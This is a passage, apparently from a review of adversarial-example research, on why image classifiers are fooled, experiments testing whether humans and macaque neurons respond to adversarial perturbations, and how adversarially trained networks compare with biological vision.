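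Another problem is that the samples start as noise. If a noise image needs only a small change before the network classifies it as a cat, the resulting sample is still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary network. The high ratio may therefore mostly reflect how little the program had to change its starting images. In that case, the measured dimension and distance largely reflect the same thing, so a correlation between them is not surprising. The network still differs from people, who do not see a cat in slightly altered noise.

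The comparison with people is weaker still, because the figure of 10 comes from photographs. People also recognise cats in line drawings, cartoons, silhouettes and very noisy pictures. A small change in any direction leaves a clear picture of a cat recognisable, so the set of images that people would call cats must extend at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. A fair comparison would use images made in the same way for people and networks, for example by altering noise until people confidently saw a cat. The number for people would probably be higher than 10, though far below 3,060 if people need to see large, coherent shapes.

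### Do these explanations compete?

In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, all three explanations hold at once. Training gives weight to each of the 10,000 weak features because it is useful, but each is also easy to reverse, which makes it non-robust. Tiny shifts to these features add up to enough to reverse the classifier's answer, which is the linear effect. As a result, nearly every input of either class lies very close to inputs that the classifier assigns to the other, as the geometric explanation requires.

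Salvatore and colleagues see a conflict with the feature explanation. They argue that if non-robust features were the only cause, robust networks would just ignore certain features, whereas their whole perceptual manifolds shrink. But ignoring faint patterns could shrink the manifolds. A network that no longer responds to such patterns needs strong visible evidence before it is 90% confident that an image shows a cat, so noise has to be changed much more to reach that confidence.

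The explanations differ more in how much each explains on its own. Nakkiran's black and white images show that a network can be vulnerable without any non-robust features in the data, and the failure of FGSM training shows that linearity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. Geometry can describe both cases, but it doesn't explain why training placed the boundary so close to the images. The feature explanation has the strongest experimental support, because researchers changed the training data and saw the predicted effect on new networks, and others reproduced the result. A similar test of the geometric explanation would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without exposing them to attacks, and measure whether they become more robust.

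## Are people and monkeys fooled by adversarial images too?

The last section covered explanations for a weakness that people supposedly do not share. Since 2018, researchers have tested that belief with images designed to change people's choices and the firing of neurons in monkeys' brains. Human vision has looked less immune as these attacks have improved, though people are still much harder to fool than an ordinary network.

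### Photographs flashed for 63 milliseconds

An image that fools many networks will often fool another. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this because they could not compute gradients through a brain. They attacked ten ImageNet networks together and, for their main test, kept only the images that fooled all ten. They gave each network a first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail a viewer would not see. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit and enough to notice on a screen.

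In the experiment, 38 people chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for a photograph that appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern followed to cut off further processing. The photograph appeared only briefly because people make almost no mistakes with longer viewing, which would hide a small effect. A short flash also leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, which makes its processing more like a network's single forward pass.

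As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture. Two networks not used in the attack were fooled by the flipped version on at most 1.5% of images, and by the upright version on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the upright version. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The average difference was about two-thirds of the standard deviation (a standardised effect size of 0.66).

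A perturbation could increase errors just by hiding the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the 2018 experiment included trials with no right answer. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with the perturbation limit raised slightly to 40/255, and have to call it a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only degraded the image, they would choose the targeted label half the time. They chose it more often than that for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage).

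The true class was obvious in most of these images on longer inspection. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbations may have hidden important parts of the picture, which could explain some of this difference and some of the original effect.

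### Fainter changes and unlimited time

To detect weaker effects, Veerabadran and colleagues stopped asking what a picture showed. They put two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, left them on the screen until the participant answered, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies might show an omelette, so the obvious content could not decide the answer. The perturbations came from an attack on six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Three versions of the experiment each had about 390 participants, recruited online:

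- In the first, one copy of a cat photograph was more cat-like to the networks and the other was less cat-like.
- In the second, one copy of a photograph of something else had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- In the third, one copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards a third class such as "truck". Some blocks of trials asked for the more cat-like image and others for the more truck-like one.

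People's choices in the first version could be explained by sharpening, which makes a cat look more like a cat. In the second, the unmirrored perturbations looked more distorted, although a further test suggested that people were not choosing on that basis. The third is the most convincing, despite its strange question, because people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on which class the researchers asked about.

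Chance in this task is 50%, since a person who sees no relevant difference will pick the predicted image half the time. Averaged over the four budgets, people picked the predicted image 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first version and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. At a budget of 2/255, people in the third version picked it on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the images picked it on 85.3%.

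If the perturbation decides some answers and a coin toss decides the rest, a score of 52% means that the perturbation decided 4 answers in 100, and a score of 85.3% means that it decided about 71. The human effect is much smaller, but chance alone would produce a bias of that size in only about 2 of every 1,000 experiments.

The bias matters because people who were completely immune would show a rate of exactly 50%. A change of 2/255 is also too faint to turn a picture of an omelette into a picture of a cat, which rules out the usual explanation that the picture really did change. People must therefore respond weakly to some of the same faint patterns as networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also worry about the effect across many people. If the bias carried over to everyday choices, someone who altered the pictures shown to a million people could shift about 20,000 of their decisions.

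But this task measures which image people choose when they have no other reason to prefer one. The perturbation slightly changed which omelette seemed more cat-like, but it did not make people mistake an omelette for a cat. When participants classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255.

People's choices also depended on the kind of network used to make the perturbation. In a further test with 396 participants and a perturbation budget of 16/255, people strongly preferred images made with vision transformers over those made with convolutional networks when asked which looked more like the target class (effect size 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow the photograph's existing outlines.

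### Can people guess what the machine saw?

An earlier dispute concerned "fooling images", which depict nothing obvious but which a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people to see whether they could guess those labels. Most of the experiments used fooling images, and the others used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. In the first, participants were told that a machine had named each image, and they chose between the machine's label and a random alternative. For a round golden blob, the choices might be "bagel", the machine's label, and "pinwheel". The image stayed on the screen until they answered. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them chose it more often than chance.

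Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance, a figure that was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often people and the machine actually agreed:

| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling image: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
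| Fooling image: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Label: eight images resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small patch of noise: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D object with an altered surface: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The two ways of counting differ most in the task with 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates, but a participant had to match it on only two of the 48 images to be counted. They also counted half of the people who matched it exactly once. Under that rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would have been counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people who did the two versions of this task matched it on as many as half the images.

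The second objection was that the alternative labels were too easy to rule out. "Pinwheel" is a poor fit for a golden blob, so a person can reach "bagel" by elimination. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and picked alternatives that shared their visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time with these alternatives and 49.8% of the time with random ones, where chance was 25%. Each condition had 100 participants. The network was more than 99% confident in its answers with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

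The choice of image also mattered. When Dujmović and colleagues used a gradient attack to make new static-like images, 200 people trying to pick the right one out of three did no better than chance. They then tested images that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically. With competing labels to choose from, pairs of networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

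Both sets of alternatives bias the measure of agreement. Random labels make agreement easy, while the competing labels make it unusually hard because they came from people looking for other things the picture could be. The task with 48 labels is perhaps the fairest. In that task, people matched the machine five times as often as chance would predict but still gave a different answer nine times in ten. People can often see why a network chose a label, but that is much less than seeing the same object. Zhou and Firestone similarly distinguish a cloud that looks like a dog from one that looks as if it is a dog.

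They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but attributed this to the limits of human eyesight. A person who can't make out a pattern may fail to use it even if their idea of a gibbon is the same as the network's. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main reason, because people fail on images whose patterns are plainly visible, and because networks also misclassify objects after obvious changes of colour or pose. Their reply is right for fooling images, but eyesight may still plausibly explain part of the gap for perturbations of one or two brightness steps.

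### Recordings from macaque cortex

Monkeys have a visual system much like ours, and researchers can record from it directly. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) fitted a network to the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter photographs, for example changing a human face towards "monkey". Both monkeys and people shifted their choices in the predicted direction. However, the changes were clearly visible, with ℓ2 lengths of 21 to 43.

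Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, studied much smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. It corresponds loosely to the layer of a network just before the labels. Their attack ran in a loop over six days:

1. Fit an adversarially trained network to predict the firing at each site.
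2. Run PGD on that network to find the perturbation that should change a site's firing the most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each, in shuffled order, and count the spikes.
4. Refit the network to the new recordings and repeat the next day.

The measure of sensitivity, for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε, was

sensitivity(ε) = average over images of [ max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

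where r is the response of a site and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means that the attack moves the response about as much as it normally varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by σ also makes it possible to compare a neuron's spikes with the output of a unit in a network.

Perturbation lengths in this work are for colour pictures with 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by two-thirds of one brightness step. Changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives a length of about 12. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two pictures were identical. When the perturbation had a length of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

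The monkey's neurons still responded to changes that small. With a change of length about 4 on average, a photograph from the category least effective at making a site fire produced as much firing as one from the most effective category. At length 10, the altered photographs produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for photographs from the most effective category. These altered photographs did not usually look like that category either.

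Units in an ordinary ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. More surprisingly, units in two networks with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The comparison also made the monkey look less sensitive relative to the networks, because Guo and colleagues used true gradients for the networks and took the worst of 100 attacks with 250 steps each, but for the monkey they could only attack the fitted model. The effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days as that model improved, so with a better model they would probably have found still more sensitivity.

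A monkey may still recognise objects as reliably as a robust network does. The brain combines signals from many neurons, and an attack on one site need not disturb the others. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in macaques in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for 50 unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for nearly imperceptible alterations of them, while activity at the six other recorded sites barely changed.

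Averaging over many neurons may therefore protect the monkey against an attack on one neuron, but not against an attack on the whole population. In further experiments, the same group pushed activity at about ten sites at once in a chosen pattern, although the effects were weaker than their model predicted. There are no comparable recordings in people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested network models of face, body and scene regions against existing human brain scans. It states that nobody yet knows how targeted noise affects the human responses themselves.

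Guo and colleagues saw two ways to reconcile sensitive neurons with seemingly robust perception. Some later stage of processing might correct the errors, or perception might be less robust than previously thought.

### Robust networks as guides to human mistakes

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the second possibility in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They made perturbations with PGD, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Then 119 people recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern, and assigned it to one of nine animal categories.

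At an ℓ2 length of 30, perturbations from a network trained with a budget of 3 stopped people from reporting the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Random noise of that length also had little effect. The supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives error rates of 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it.

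The attack could also steer people toward a particular category, which they then picked 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same perturbation budget had no effect. Longer viewing didn't help much. With a perturbation of length 20, the disruption was about the same for exposures of up to 800 milliseconds.

A length of 30 is small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130. But spread evenly, it moves every value by about 20/255, which is two and a half times the standard ℓ∞ budget. A year before the 2023 study, Guo and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, criticised the 2018 experiment because its budget of 32/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of up to 48.7. They argued that above about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in another object. The criticism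 is only partly fair to the 2018 study, because a limit of 32/255 on every value rules out pasting in an object, though not adding a faint image of one. It applies more directly to the main 2023 results, because an ℓ2 budget allows large changes in a small area.

The robust networks' perturbations contain recognisable parts of the target animal, so people who answer "dog" may be correctly reporting what the picture now shows. The attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer matched their labels raised the same doubt. Elsayed and colleagues faced it with one of their own images, a cat that looked like a dog even on long inspection. They could not say whether it was objectively a dog or a cat that fooled people, since no real animal was ever in front of a camera. They suggested using tasks with provable answers, such as arithmetic, instead.

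The comparison between people and networks holds however the images are described, because both saw the same ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested a second robust network, trained separately from the one that made the perturbations. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted that network. This result concerns only how much an image must change to alter an answer. Reznik and colleagues, discussed in the next section, argue that a robust network need not categorise images as people do.

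### Nobody can follow a person's gradient

An attacker with a network's weights can compute the gradient, which is the slope for each of a picture's 150,528 values, in one backward pass. To measure a person's gradient, a researcher would have to change the values one at a time and ask about each change. At one answer per second, without mistakes or rest, this would take about 42 hours. The attacks that Guo and colleagues ran on network units used up to 25,000 gradients per image. People also answer "cat" or "dog" instead of giving a probability to several decimal places, so most tiny changes would produce no measurable difference.

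For this reason, no one has made a white-box attack on a brain. Researchers made every altered image in these experiments using an artificial network as a substitute for the brain, even when they had fitted that network to recordings from the animal. This is a weak test by the standards researchers apply to machine defences. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was much more accurate against attacks made with an independently trained copy than against attacks made with its own weights. All the human results come from attacks made with a substitute, and those substitutes match the brain much less closely than the copy matched the CIFAR-10 network.

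Everyday experience is even weaker evidence. People look at countless pictures without noticing anything like an adversarial example, but nobody chose those pictures to fool them. Networks also handle random noise well, even though adversarial attacks fool them easily.

In the 2023 experiments, replacing an ordinary source network with a robust one raised the disruption from almost nothing to about 90%, with the same task and budget. People had therefore seemed immune to earlier attacks partly because ordinary networks failed to find the changes that affect people. An attack can fail to transfer because the target is robust or because the source is a poor model of the target, and the earlier experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

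Weaker attacks do not explain the whole difference between people and ordinary networks. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared 52% with 85.3%, the attacker had no access to the network's weights either, although the network had far more in common with the source networks than a person does. The factor of two between people and the second robust network also comes from a comparison in which the attacker had access to neither. None of these studies reports people misnaming a clear photograph after a change they could not detect, which an ordinary network does routinely.

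Measured human sensitivity is a lower bound, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo stress about their own figures, and better models of the brain can only raise it. Guo and colleagues proposed running their loop on people's choices, refitting the model after each round of answers. That would still not be a white-box attack, but it would test people with attacks designed for people. Most experiments so far have used attacks designed for machines.

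## Does adversarial training make a network see more as people do?

A network can resist perturbations within a given budget without otherwise resembling human vision, but the last section gave two signs of a resemblance. Guo and colleagues found units in robust networks that were about as sensitive to perturbations as neurons in a monkey, and perturbations made with robust networks changed people's answers when those made with ordinary networks did not. Several other tests also place robust networks closer to biological vision than ordinary ones. But robust networks still classify many pictures differently from people, and the more robust of these networks have not turned out to match people's answers more closely.

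### Gradients that look like objects

The gradient of the loss has one slope for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks the largest slopes followed the outlines and parts of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

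The same group also ran PGD with perturbation limits far larger than those used in training. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original picture, while attacks on robust networks produced pictures with recognisable features of the wrong class.

A linear model shows why this might happen. The gradient of its score is its list of weights. The adversarially trained classifier that told fives from sevens gave no weight to weakly correlated pixels, so its gradient shows mainly the strokes that distinguish the two digits. In a deep network, an attacker can exploit a slope along a faint pattern, and adversarial training flattens it. The slopes that remain tend to belong to patterns too strong for an attacker to reverse within the budget, and people can usually see those patterns.

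The researchers judged the pictures by eye, which weakens this evidence. A gradient also describes what a network responds to near one photograph, and gives little information about what the network ignores.

### Images that a network cannot tell from a photograph

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, because the eye reduces every mixture to the responses of three kinds of cell. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural photograph does.

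An adversarial example changes a network's response even though it looks unchanged to a person, which shows that the network is too sensitive. Metamers test whether the network is also too insensitive. A metamer differs from the original image but produces the same response in the network, and researchers check whether people still see the same object in it. Adversarial training directly addresses only the excessive sensitivity. It could make the insensitivity worse, as it did for the MNIST networks that failed to respond to changes from one digit to another.

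Feather and colleagues made each metamer as follows:

1. Run a photograph x₀ through the network and record the list of values a(x₀) at one stage.
2. Start a new image x from random noise.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the pixels of x, by gradient descent, to reduce ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖.
4. Accept x only if its values match those of the photograph far better than the values of two random photographs match each other, and if the network gives x and x₀ the same label.

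Each stage of these networks computes its values from the stage before, so once one stage matches, all later stages match too. Matching a stage is a much tighter constraint than the one Salvatore and colleagues used to sample perceptual manifolds, which only required an image to reach 90% probability for a class.

Participants then said which of 16 categories each image showed, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments, metamers from early stages resembled the photograph, but those from late stages mostly looked like noise, and participants recognized them at close to chance. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognize, and neither were those from networks trained on restyled pictures, which push a network to rely more on shape and less on texture.

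All five adversarially trained vision networks had more recognisable metamers than their ordinary counterparts. To test whether any perturbation of the training images would work as well, Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size, which did not give the same benefit. They also tested whether the adversarially trained networks' metamers were easier to recognise only because they were smoother. Penalising roughness made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier for people to recognise, but not as much as adversarial training did.

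In every network, metamers from late stages were still harder for people to recognise than natural photographs. The 16-way task probably understates the gap between human and machine vision, since people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted picture when there are only 16 to choose from.

Whether a network had adversarial training also mattered more than how robust it was. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, that result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Two versions of AlexNet made robust by design changes, not adversarial training, provide better evidence. They were about equally robust, but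 people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes the metamers recognisable.

They then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 stages of different networks, the metamers people recognised were largely the ones other networks recognised. Much of what an ordinary network wrongly ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these quirks. Crawford and colleagues reached a similar view of adversarial examples when they found that adversarial training also protects against bugs.

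The metamer test can show that a network ignores things people need, but passing it does not by itself show that the network recognises objects as people do. A network that only copied its input would pass perfectly, because the only image that matched a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

If a network computes what a neuron computes, researchers should be able to use it to design images that raise or lower the neuron's firing. Gaziv and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When they targeted combinations of about ten sites in macaque cortex, the images shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times its usual standard deviation, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. They did not test an ordinarily trained network, so their results show that an adversarially trained network can be used to steer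 neurons, but not that it works better than an ordinary one.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from face-selective regions of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) in macaques. They fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to the neural responses to 800 photographs, and the two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

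For each of the five most reliable sites, Prince and colleagues used each model to produce 11 versions of each of ten photographs. The versions were designed to raise the site's firing in even steps, from below its response to the original photograph to above it. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and recorded firing averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model's changes emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images that one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

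The study was small, with five sites per monkey and one pair of networks, but later work from the same project suggests the same conclusion. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques and images made with ten networks. Images made with an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer steered neurons consistently, although most of the ten networks had predicted responses to natural images about equally well.

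Two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) attribute this to some patterns varying little in natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to coarse shading, x₁, but the fitted model is x₁ + 5x₂, where x₂ is a fine-grained pattern. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs and x₂ only 0.1, the 5x₂ term adds a typical error of 0.5, and the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at above 0.99.

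To raise the predicted response as fast as possible, however, the model has to change x₂ five times as much as x₁. A change of length 1 in that direction raises the predicted response by 5.1 and the real one by 0.2. In the experiments, models that failed to steer neurons tended to produce fine-grained changes. Some could still predict which images made by other models would work, as the model in the example could if those images changed only the shading. Adversarial training probably helps by making a network less responsive to faint, fine patterns, which makes a term like 5x₂ smaller.

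The same thing seems to happen in hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, synthesised sounds for which an ordinary and a robust network predicted different responses in the human auditory cortex. When people listened to these sounds in a brain scanner, the robust network's predictions were substantially more accurate than the ordinary network's in every region tested. With natural sounds, this difference in accuracy disappeared.

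### Straighter paths through video

A network turns each frame of a video into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The video becomes a path through that space, and curvature measures how sharply the path turns. If xₜ is the point for frame t, the step from the previous frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps.

If a bright dot moves one pixel to the right per frame across a row of three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This path turns 120 degrees between its first step, (−1, 1, 0), and its second, (0, −1, 1). A representation that stored only the dot's position would go from 1 to 2 to 3, which is a straight line. Hénaff and colleagues (2019) found that people's perception of natural videos follows straighter paths than the pixels do. A straight path could make it easier to predict what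 comes next.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured the curvature of the paths that videos trace through many networks. In the last layers of ordinary recognition networks, including vision transformers, the paths were more curved than in the pixels. Adversarially trained networks always had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and in most of them the paths were straighter than in the pixels. On a set of unfamiliar videos, a robust ResNet-50 also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame than an ordinary one did. The study predates the strongest recent robust networks.

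Discarding detail might explain part of this straightening, but it cannot explain all of it. Blurring the moving dot into a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to the distance moved per frame, reduces the angle from 120 degrees to about 65. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, so some straightening would be unsurprising. But networks designed to filter out fine detail before shrinking an image did not straighten videos the way adversarially trained ones did, and neither did networks trained to withstand common image damage.

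The effect also depended on the task. Adversarial training only slightly straightened the paths in networks that label every pixel of a picture, and these paths remained more curved than those of the pixels themselves. Harrington and colleagues argue that such a network has to follow every movement in the video, so a straight path would not help it, whereas a network that names the main object benefits from a stable answer. Straightness is also only one property, so two systems could both follow straight paths and still arrange the same pictures quite differently.

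### Which pictures are hard for monkeys and for networks

A more direct comparison is whether the same individual pictures are easy or hard for a network and a brain to classify. Accuracy alone does not show this, because a monkey's neurons and a network might both separate cars from planes 94% of the time, yet one might have the most trouble with cars seen from the front and the other with cars against the sky.

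Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. The recordings covered about 100 neurons per animal in IT and in V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. For each pair of classes, they found the weighted sum of neural responses that best separated the two classes. This sum is a picture's decision variable. With cars and planes, for example, it is strongly positive for an obvious car, strongly negative for an obvious plane and near zero for a doubtful case. They computed the same kind of variable from each network's last layer before the label scores.

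Decision variable correlation is the correlation between the two sets of scores, computed within each class and then averaged. Pooling the classes would produce a high correlation between any two accurate observers, even if they disagreed about every individual car, because both give cars higher scores than planes.

Noisy recordings lower a correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and divided by how well the halves agreed:

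corrected correlation = r(between observers) / √( r(halves of A) × r(halves of B) )

If the network's and the monkey's results correlate at 0.3, and the two halves of each observer's data correlate at 0.8 for the network and 0.45 for the monkey, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / √(0.8 × 0.45) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

These were the averages:

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
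| 43 ordinary networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets and the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks and each other | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that adversarial training made networks less like monkeys, since the ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 0.05. But there is no sign that it made them more like monkeys, and both figures are about half the agreement between the two monkeys. The robust networks resembled one another more than the monkeys did, even though their architectures differed. Adversarial training therefore seems to make networks judge pictures more like one another, but not more like monkeys.

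The figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, so another pair might agree more or less. The monkeys looked at the pictures without making any choices, so the scores assume that the brain combines its neurons' responses using the best weighted sum. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that the classes may matter less to a monkey than to a person.

These results fit the steering experiments better than they first appear to. Prince and colleagues also found the ordinary and robust models about equal on natural photographs, and Skrill and colleagues found the same with natural sounds. The robust models did better only on stimuli designed to separate them from the ordinary ones. The pictures in Qian's study, which showed objects pasted onto natural scenes, were not designed to separate networks.

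### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people directly, using controversial stimuli, images made so that two models confidently disagree. They describe earlier experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones. In those experiments, the images made for pairs of robust networks often showed nothing recognisable, so people's answers gave little information about the boundaries between categories.

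To get recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues did not search through pixels. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a blend of classes into a realistic picture. Their program adjusted 130 inputs, 128 for the random numbers and two for the blend. For networks f and g with target classes A and B, it looked for a picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

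If "lion" and "race car" each get a probability of 0.9, the sum is about 0.21. If "lion" gets 0.99 but "race car" gets only 0.01, the sum is about 4.6, so the search has to find a candidate for which both networks give high probabilities. The program used an evolutionary method, which generates a group of candidates, keeps information about the best ones and generates new ones near them. This method needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot misdirect the search.

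The researchers chose four robust ImageNet networks and eight classes, giving six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of target classes. They kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of network pair and class pair, or 1,008 in total. Sixty participants recruited online each judged 168 pictures, with no time limit. For each one, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each picture received ten judgements.

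Here is how often each network agreed with people on the pictures aimed at it:

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Participants usually agreed with one another, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This estimates the noise ceiling, the best agreement any model could reach given how much people disagree. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants were certain, the networks matched their choices 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants did so at least 92.6% of the time.

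A finer measure, which also took account of confidence, ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. ResNet-101 scored 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148, both slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

### Was the chance result built in?

The four agreement figures average exactly 50%. The design made this almost unavoidable, because two networks give different labels to each picture, and a person choosing between those labels agrees with one network and disagrees with the other. But the design did not determine each network's figure. If one network's category boundaries had matched people's, it could have agreed with them about 86% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

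Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They simulated human choices from one network's predictions, adding enough randomness to match the real disagreement between people. They did this for each of the four networks in turn, and each network's predictions matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on pictures aimed at it. A score of 50% was therefore not inevitable for any of the networks.

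The result therefore shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others, and that each confidently mislabels many pictures on which people agree. But the search kept only pictures on which one of two networks had to be wrong, so the result does not mean that robust networks are generally no better than chance.

Networks that the search had not targeted give a better estimate of the usual gap. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more networks from RobustBench on all the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' margin over chance was a little over half the participants' margin. The choice of pictures may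 still understate the networks' usual agreement with people, because pictures on which two robust networks disagree are probably hard for similar networks.

Size, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD did not predict which of the 17 networks agreed best with people. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. As with metamers, the sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship, but the results give no reason to expect networks that rank higher on the leaderboard to be closer to human judgement.

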